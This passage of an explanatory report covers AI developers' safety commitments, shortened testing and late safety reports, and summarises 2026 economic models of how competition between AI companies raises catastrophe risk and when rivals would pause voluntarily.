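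### Computing power, testing time and safety reports

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023. It created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July, to be used over the four years. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would have been about 7% of its total after one year and 2% after two.

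The team had existed for less than a year when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests.

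Competition is a plausible reason, because the same chips could serve customers or train the next product. But Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman in November 2023 probably also weakened his own team's position. A monopolist that wanted more revenue might have made the same choice.

Reports of shortened testing point more directly to pressure from rivals. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI had launched the model on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

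In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One tester of GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. That same month, it described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower examinations by experts. A model that differs only slightly from the previous one may also need less testing. These explanations could be right, but to judge them, outsiders would need to know what the shorter tests missed.

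Several developers also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later. Customers and regulators therefore had no report to help them judge these models' safety at release.

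The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes grades that a panel of outside experts gives to AI developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) received a D or D−. No company did better than a D on its plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI systems as capable as people.

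The grades do not show why the companies did badly. The ranking is evidence against the simplest form of the selection argument, because the three companies with the highest grades were among those with the strongest models. But rich companies can afford more safety staff, so their caution may result from their success.

### Competition or something else

Changed technical judgement, weak regulation and unworkable early rules could also explain why companies loosened their safety policies. Each would leave different evidence.

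If a company's technical judgement had changed, it should be able to show that the danger was smaller than it had thought or that a safeguard did not work. It would also change its pledge whether or not it had rivals. Anthropic did not claim that its models had become less dangerous. In the same policy, it recommended a standard for the whole industry that it would no longer promise to meet alone.

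In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for a strong argument, which may well be a better rule. It promises to delay to meet that requirement when it has a clear lead, so it considers the rule workable, but whether it will delay depends on how close its rivals are. Unworkable old rules would not explain this condition, because Anthropic could have replaced them with equally strict ones that were easier to apply. It did something like this in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between tests.

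This is the best evidence in these documents that competition mattered, although it relies on Anthropic's own account, and a company is more comfortable blaming rivals than admitting that it wants the revenue. The promise to delay when ahead may constrain Anthropic little, because the leading models on Epoch AI's index typically held first place for only about seven weeks, and Anthropic would need clear evidence of a much more secure lead before the promise applied.

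Weak regulation and competition overlap as explanations for why a company might neglect safety. Anthropic says it needs regulation because a pause would let unregulated rivals overtake it, a problem that a company without rivals would not have. But weak regulation can also lead a monopolist to neglect safety, since nobody makes it pay for the harm. Comparing companies' behavior before and after a binding law would help separate the two effects.

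Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, as its old policy required, and said the burden had been reasonable. It dropped its promise to pause before ever having to pause under it. This suggests that a voluntary rule can work while its burden is light, but does not show whether rivals or investors make heavier rules hard to keep.

If competition shortens safety work, companies are likely to test their models for less time when a rival is about to launch. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and inexpensive model, Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement shows that a rival can influence a release schedule, but not that OpenAI reduced its testing to meet the new dates. Developers seldom say how long they tested each model, so outsiders cannot check across many releases whether rival launches shorten testing.

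Conditional promises can also fail when nobody wants to race, because, as in a coordination game, each developer has to trust the others to hold back too. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions for delaying have been met.

### Releases that companies held back

Developers did sometimes delay releases. Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude to the public in March 2023. Nobody can know how many customers Anthropic lost by waiting, but the number may have been large, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and improving it before release.

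Such delays continued after the commercial race began. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in several years, and Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests. It released the model in August. The model was free, so the delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue, but the company could not have undone a mistake once others had downloaded the model.

The most important case before mid-2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but did not sell it to the general public. It gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Amodei later called the model proof that AI had become important to national security.

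Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model, which is evidence against the claim that competition always forces a company to release whatever it has. But the sacrifice was smaller than it may seem, because Anthropic continued to sell its other models, the limited release saved computing power, and the announcement drew a great deal of attention to the company. Anthropic also had a lead in this capability, which is when the Oxford race model predicts the most caution.

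Holding back a release also differs from the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write code and help develop the next model. The public faces less risk of misuse in the meantime, but the company does not have to slow its progress towards general AI.

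## June to November 2026: models of how much risk competition adds

Two economics working papers in 2026 used models to study how much danger competition between AI developers adds. Economists can remove a developer's rivals in a model and see what changes, which they cannot do with the companies' own records because today's developers all have rivals. One paper compares industries with few firms and industries with many. The other calculates the risk when three developers race and when a common rule slows all three.

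### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, a firm that spends more on safety develops general AI more slowly and is less likely to get there first, but its AI is less likely to cause an existential disaster.

When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A firm with many rivals has more to gain by hurrying. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms works 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. For one of ten equal firms, the chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. A firm without rivals cannot improve its chance by hurrying, because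 it is already 100%.

Above a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that reaching general AI has a negative expected value for every firm, yet they still race. In an example with invented numbers, safe general AI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster is worth −150 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The winner expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, and each loser expects −75. Every firm would be better off if nobody built general AI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −75, so it does better to stay in for a chance of winning and expecting −25 instead.

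The expected harm from the disaster is 75 for both the winner and the loser, so it cancels out when a firm compares winning with losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same cancellation. The harm cancels out completely only if a firm's own choices don't affect the danger. A firm that can make its own AI safer still has some reason to do so, because it might win.

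According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause are consistent with this explanation. But an executive who thought the danger was small, or who trusted rivals less than their own company, might behave the same way.

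### Fewer firms or poorer firms

If every firm gets more resources, general AI always arrives sooner. It is also less dangerous if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if the number is above it.

Impatience can explain the difference. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year, and extra caution would lengthen a ten-year race by a year. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from general AI, so the delay reduces the value of that gain by about 5%. With five times the resources, the race takes two years, the same caution adds about ten weeks, and the reduction is about 1%, so richer firms lose less by being careful. Above the critical number, firms expect to lose from general AI, so they benefit from postponing it. Extra resources shrink that benefit from about 5% of the loss to about 1%, which gives firms less reason to be careful.

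A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. The critical number of firms depends on how much they value winning and how much they fear a disaster, and nobody knows what it is for the real industry. Mergers are less risky in this model because they reduce the pressure for speed, though they would also leave fewer firms in control of general AI. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and progress.

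A credible commitment by one firm can also slow the others. In the invented example, suppose a rival becomes so careful that its AI has only a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Losing to that rival is now worth −30 to a firm instead of −75. Winning is still worth −25, so the advantage of winning falls from 50 to 5, and the firm has much less reason to hurry.

A cautious public project would work in the same way, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can improve the outcome in some conditions. But it would have to be a serious contender, because private firms have no reason to adjust to a rival that cannot win. The projects governments have proposed so far are far too small to compete seriously.

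Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition may also lead firms to delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments. They found a race to the bottom more likely when firms' technologies are more alike, as those of the leading developers arguably are. Waiting to learn from rivals also works only for failures that the firm survives.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* classifies the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a static game, in which each firm chooses once. Like the Oxford model, their model therefore cannot show whether firms that respond to each other would cooperate or speed up.

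### A race with dates

In November, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published calculations of how much faster and more dangerous a race is than development under a common rule. They cover a *takeoff period*, which starts with an AI that can fully automate coding and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the main case, three developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Both figures are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026.

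In the race, each developer divides its computing power among customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Total computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. The developers therefore take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second.

Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model safer. At the 5% share, a year of research cuts the danger at any given capability and pace to about 36% of its previous level. A model in use can cause a catastrophe at any time, so the total risk from use grows each month. Training a stronger model is also dangerous, because nobody yet knows its properties, and that danger depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Developers that slow down reach each level of capability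 with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger from the models they already have.

Cutting research delays arrival less than one might expect. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles in a year when computing power quadruples, even before counting the help from better AI. Let *x* be the percentage of computing power that goes to research and *T* the arrival date in months. The research effort a developer has accumulated by month *T* is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1). Every developer needs the same total to finish, and the race fixes that total at a share of 50% and a date of 18 months. Since 2^1.5 − 1 is about 1.83, the arrival date at any other share follows from

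2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

At a research share of 25%, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is about 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays arrival by only about four months. A much longer delay requires almost stopping research. To delay arrival to 69 months, a developer would have to cut its research share to 0.06%, about one eight-hundredth of its racing level.

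### Why one developer will not wait

The developers in Gan's model compete for a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other therefore wins 55% of the time, up from a third when all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three.

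If all three racing developers slowed enough to finish a month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%, which raises the chance of survival by about 9% in relative terms. Discounting would reduce their expected payoff by only 0.25%, and each developer's odds of winning would stay the same, so they would accept the delay if they decided together.

A developer that waits alone benefits much less. Only a third of the danger comes from its own work, so its delay improves everyone's chance of survival by only about 2.75%. It loses the same 0.25% through discounting, and its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. Because the prize is three times as large as each developer's other stake, the lower chance of winning reduces its expected payoff by 2.5%. The two losses cancel out the gain, so the developer does not slow down.

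In this model, a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. That level is 0.06%. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, compared with 18 in the race, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 75%.

### The contest and the hazard externality

The race differs from the common rule because developers compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds (the hazard externality). Gan removed these two forces one at a time. The 37 months in the table follow from the arrival formula.

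| Forces at work | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

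The order matters because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much reason to slow down, so the externality triples the effect of the contest. No single percentage can therefore measure the contest's share of the risk. With either force alone, research would be at a small fraction of its racing level.

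By the same formulas, a monopolist would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would bear the whole industry's loss and have no rivals to beat. Rivalry therefore causes all of the added danger in the model. But the model leaves out the losses of people with no stake in a developer, and a monopolist that ignored those losses could still move far too fast for the public's good. The model also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting almost six years for better AI, and counting that loss would favour a faster pace.

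The risk rises sharply with the number of developers. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five put in 95%, the most that the 5% safety share allows, and face an 81% chance. Unlike the firms in the June paper, each newcomer in this model brings its own computing power. The figures also assume that adding a developer does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given pace. If it does, developers may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

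### Using the extra time

The common rule assumes that the developers can take 69 months. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which could overtake them long before then. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best common research share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

Much of that remaining risk comes from another assumption, that safety research never gets more than 5% of computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same scenario to a single developer that can move its computing power to safety research. The developer first puts all of it into safety research, then follows the original development path up to a year late. After a year, computing power has quadrupled, so the developer can match the original pace of research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and put the rest into safety.

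This plan also finishes within 30 months but leaves only an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the main scenario assumes. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and would lose 13% of the value of five years' service. How developers use a delay may therefore matter more than its length. But rivals would have to accept the same plan, and a company without customers would need investors willing to pay for two years of safety research.

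### One careful developer

In Gan's model of the race, one developer can cut its research to the level of the common rule while its two rivals remain unrestricted. The rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three developers.

Most of the improvement comes directly from the careful developer. If its rivals ignored it, the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 points. Being careful, however, means the developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and under the contest formula its chance of winning falls from a third to about 1%.

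An 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would benefit the public enormously, even if it is small compared with the effect of a common rule. The result supports Anthropic's claim that a developer that pauses alone would fall behind, but it gives less support to the idea that such a pause would achieve nothing.

The two papers differ on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment. In Gan's model, the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times each developer's other stake, and speed up if it is less. In the main case the prize is exactly three times that stake, so a slight slowdown by one developer would have almost no effect on the others.

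### Publishing every finding

Open source could remove both forces without a common rule, if every developer published its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward, so each would weigh the full danger its work adds against the full time it saves. The average research share in Gan's model then falls to the same 0.06%.

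This depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that publishes three months late gets a three-month head start, which gives it a reason to race. Secret research has the same effect. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the developers published. Today's open-weight models fall far short of full publication, because a developer can release a model's weights while keeping its training methods and its next model secret. The theoretical model also includes nothing that would make a developer publish a valuable discovery.

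### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it lets each developer choose its own pace and does not reduce the reward for arriving first. This conclusion follows almost directly from the design of the model, in which only a limit on speed or a change in incentives could slow the developers.

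The audits could still make development safer. If they led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1%. The race would remain dangerous partly because developers would respond to better protection by going faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

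Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If safety research were 25% more productive and developers kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, developers respond by speeding up, so the chance falls only to 66%.

The reduction to 53.6% is larger than what one developer achieves by almost stopping its research, so an accord that raised safety effort this much would be well worth having. However, the accord calls for controls and audits, not a minimum share of computing power for safety. The model may also overstate how much developers would speed up in response. If they put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, they would have none left to serve customers. The model leaves out revenue during the race, but real developers need it to pay for their computing power.

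### Testing the numbers

The AI Futures Project offered its figures of 75% and 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The three companies and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation also come from its example. Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would bring the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper that nobody has measured that productivity.

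Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength that would make them do so. The model therefore cannot confirm that real developers race because of the prize. It supports the narrower claim that impatience and the hazard externality are not enough to explain such speed if the danger is as high as 75% and developers understand this.

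Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in the race, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 to misaligned AI taking over by 2100.

| Result | 75% danger in the race | 25% danger in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Gap between the race and the rule | 69 points | 21 points |
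| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that the contest closes if it goes last | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the race is still much faster and more dangerous than development under the common rule. But the contest for the prize is no longer clearly the main cause, because the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average. The claim that competition adds danger is therefore more robust to this change than the claim that the prize is mostly responsible.

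The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so developers that hurry avoid more exposure to the models they already have, and no strength of contest makes them settle at a 50% research share. If the contest keeps its original strength, developers facing a nine-month takeoff choose a 95% research share and finish in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan cites forecasts with median lengths between nine and 18 months, so the fit fails for a realistic part of the range.

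If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger from existing models, and even the common rule would not slow the developers. If safety research is three-quarters as productive as in the main case, the race becomes more dangerous than in that case, and the racing developers put 95% into research and face an 89% chance of catastrophe.

The model also fixes each developer's research share throughout, although three-quarters of the danger in the race falls in the second half of the capability scale. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that slowed developers only near the end might achieve more safety with less delay.

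The fit fails for a different reason when the danger in the race is below about 12%. Impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to make developers put more than half of their computing power into research, even with no prize for being first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are between 5% and 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Developers who believed such figures would put that much computing power into research even without a contest, and a smaller prize would do little to slow them.

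## July to September 2026: models of when rival companies would slow down unforced

Gan's common rule needs somebody to impose it. Two heads of frontier developers have suggested that they would slow down without such a rule, as long as everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause that all his rivals would join, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

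In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would stop voluntarily, and what would keep them from stopping.

### Where two watchful rivals stop

Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, with a hazard rate that depends only on the leader's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

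A firm deciding whether to go a little further weighs the percentage rise in its profit against the chance of losing everything. Suppose the firms share a fixed prize, and a firm at level *x* with a rival at level *y* gets a share of *e*^(0.4*x*) / (*e*^(0.4*x*) + *e*^(0.4*y*)). A firm that is one level ahead then gets about 60%. Suppose also that the firms advance one level a year, and that the yearly hazard rate is 0.05 times the leader's level.

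For tied firms, profit rises at a rate of 0.4/2, or 20%, per level. At level 2, another tenth of a level raises a firm's profit by about 2% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, so the firm wants to continue. At level 4, the gain and the risk are both about 2%.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past level 4. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because any further gain would be smaller than the added risk. The same holds for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will follow.

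Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leader always gets at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had stayed at level zero. Such a firm would already hold most of the prize, so it would gain less from going further. Its profit rises at a rate of 0.4/(*e*^(0.4*t*) + 1) at level *t*, which falls to the hazard rate at about level 2.3. The race in the example therefore ends somewhere between 2.3 and 4.

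That is a poor result for the firms. The prize is fixed, so two tied firms get half each at level 4, as they did at level 0, but they have now run a 33% risk of disaster, or 12% if the leader stopped at 2.3. Some of that risk would be worth taking if better technology made the prize larger, as it presumably does in AI.

A greater danger makes the firms stop sooner. If the hazard rate at every level doubles, they stop by level 2, when the total risk is only 18%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race because the catastrophe cancels out. Here it matters because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too, which removes the danger.

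### Slow news and distrust

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing and risking a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, disaster takes a year on average to arrive while either firm is advancing (taking the model's unit of time as a year). Both firms would therefore like to stop immediately. If they do, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 1.18 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival never stops gets 0.74 years' worth.

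With these numbers, stopping first is better than racing forever if the rival notices within 15 years on average. With longer delays, racing until disaster and stopping together are both equilibria. The limit is so long because stopping together is worth far more than racing.

With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second because the second to stop ends up with better technology. Both therefore hold out and go further than they would with instant detection. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the extra distance is roughly proportional to the delay. Their proof assumes the hazard rate has an upper limit, so it does not cover the earlier example, in which the rate grows with every level.

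Distrust, where each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, and they divide it into three zones. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. In the middle zone, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out, and the more two rational firms trust each other, the less likely they are to race forever.

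The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example. The percentages are the trust that puts a firm in each zone.

| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Low trust: only racing | Middle: stopping or racing | High trust: stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30.1% | Above 30.1% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | Above 17.4% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | None | Above 7.9% |

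If two firms each give the other an 8.3% chance of being rational, they may manage to stop together when the detection delay is four years. With a two-year delay, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With a six-month delay, they are in the high-trust zone. Faster detection therefore makes the outcome worse at first and improves it only once the delay is short enough.

The harm comes from firms being tempted to wait for proof that their rival has stopped. Suppose two rational firms are due to stop on the same day, and one considers carrying on until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If the rival did stop, and news of this takes four years to arrive, waiting prolongs the danger at a cost equivalent to 5.9 years of profit. If the rival never stops, carrying on saves the firm from losing 0.44 years of profit by falling behind. When the firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its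 rival will stop, the expected cost of waiting is 0.49 years of profit and the expected saving is 0.40, so it stops on the agreed day.

When news takes only two years to arrive, waiting costs 4.5 years of profit instead of 5.9. The expected cost falls to 0.38, less than the saving, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Once news takes less than about seven months to arrive, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow.

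The trust levels in the table are low because the danger is extreme. If a disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, the threshold in the last row would rise from 7.9% to 19%. In an August revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that faster detection alone does not necessarily solve the problem. Inspectors who can quickly report that a company has stopped help most when its rivals already expect one another to respond.

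### When firms can pause and resume

Real companies can restart paused projects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September paper by the same economists, allows for this by letting each firm pick a speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading AI is no more capable than safety can handle. Above that level there is a hazard rate, λ, which persists during a pause until safety catches up.

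Two firms on the safety line can race at speed 1, or pace themselves at speed *g* and run no risk. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β, so if both race, their profits grow at α − β. If α − β is 0.1 a year and *g* is 0.5, profits grow 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace themselves. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but carries a yearly risk of λ. If this hazard rate is the same everywhere above the line, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which here is 5% a year.

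That condition alone does not rule out racing, because neither firm can choose joint pacing by itself. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, on the safety line, and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader avoids the danger for a while but gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its own profit. It gains by slowing only if λ is greater than that. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this second cutoff is 15%.

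The table shows the three possible cases for these numbers and an interest rate of 15%, with payoffs in years of current profit.

| Yearly hazard rate above the safety line | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the firms have no coordination problem, because both prefer to race. The public might not want them to, since that rate implies a 26% chance of disaster over ten years. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's losses.

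At 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. A firm that slows down alone may lose little. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then races, gets only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but even that loss is enough to deter a profit-maximising firm.

The race experiment described earlier has the same three cases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* calculates the equilibria for players who must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe. Only unsafe play is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51%, and only safe play is when it is above 92%. Both are equilibria between those values. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% were both in this middle range, which may help explain why the 90% group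 played no more safely than the 60% group.

Firms can also wait too long to pace. Firms already above the safety line have to pause and remain in danger until safety catches up. At a 10% hazard rate, tied firms in the example prefer this to racing only if the pause would last less than about 3.2 years. Even at 20%, the limit is 5.2 years. "Pacing only" therefore describes firms that start near the line, and an agreement that would have worked early in a race may not work later.

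Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive, since firms on the line can then move faster without risk. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. At a 10% hazard rate, racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Academic alignment research could therefore help even if no law forces companies to wait for it, because they would lose less by waiting. But the model assumes that safety advances on its own and that every firm benefits from it without giving anything up, which is in doubt when a company decides whether to adopt a method.

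### Models that rivals cannot see

In the middle case, the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever after any breach. This works only if each firm can detect a breach by the other.

AI companies often use a new model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the model, and it earns no profit and creates no danger. A firm that should be going at half speed but secretly races through a one-year lag gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress. Its rival will race once it finds out, but by then the firm that cheated has a lasting lead.

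The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the numbers used above, joint pacing is possible at a hazard rate of 5.5% only if the lag is no longer than about six months. The limit is a year at 6% and nearly six years at 10%. From 15% upwards, any lag is tolerable because the firms are too frightened to cheat. Secrecy therefore does most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. OpenAI had GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, which would be too long at 5.5%.

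Firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could report that progress. This would make pacing possible in more cases, but racing would remain an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

The later paper is more encouraging about transparency than *Racing to Ruin*, mainly because its firms know that their rival is rational. A firm that sees its rival pacing therefore does not need to wait for further proof. The later paper also assumes that secret AI models are harmless until deployment, which understates the problem, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

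*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries and finds that cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs each country no more than it gains by cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to get ahead, so more monitoring is needed. In the paper's example, voluntary cooperation remains possible until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in this model as well.

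### Two equal firms and a known danger

Both papers describe two identical firms, whereas the actual race has several unequal ones. Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more or less reckless. A leader and a laggard may also want different things. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competing countries, the leader prefers to pause at some levels of danger where the laggard would still rather race to close the gap. The laggard would then have to be paid or forced to stop.

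*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that danger ends when development does. A company that stops developing AI would presumably still sell its existing models, and those could cause a disaster later. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the risk reached at the frontier remains after everyone has stopped. The incentive to stop then depends on how fast the danger is growing relative to its current level, because stopping prevents only the increase.

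In the first example, with an interest rate of 10%, tied firms below level 3 would then have reason to stop at once. Above level 3 they would have reason to continue despite the greater danger, because they already expect to lose so much that a little more risk hardly matters. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. If it applies to AI, it would be a mistake to wait until the danger is obvious before negotiating a pause.

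The least realistic assumption is probably that both firms know the hazard rate and agree on it. Suppose that in the last model one firm believes the rate is 10% a year and the other believes it is 3%, while their technology and potential profits are the same. The first firm would pace if the second did. The second expects a payoff of 12.5 from racing and 10 from pacing, so it races whatever the first does, and the first then races too. The first firm can't distinguish its rival from the irrational type that never stops, although the rival is acting rationally given its beliefs.

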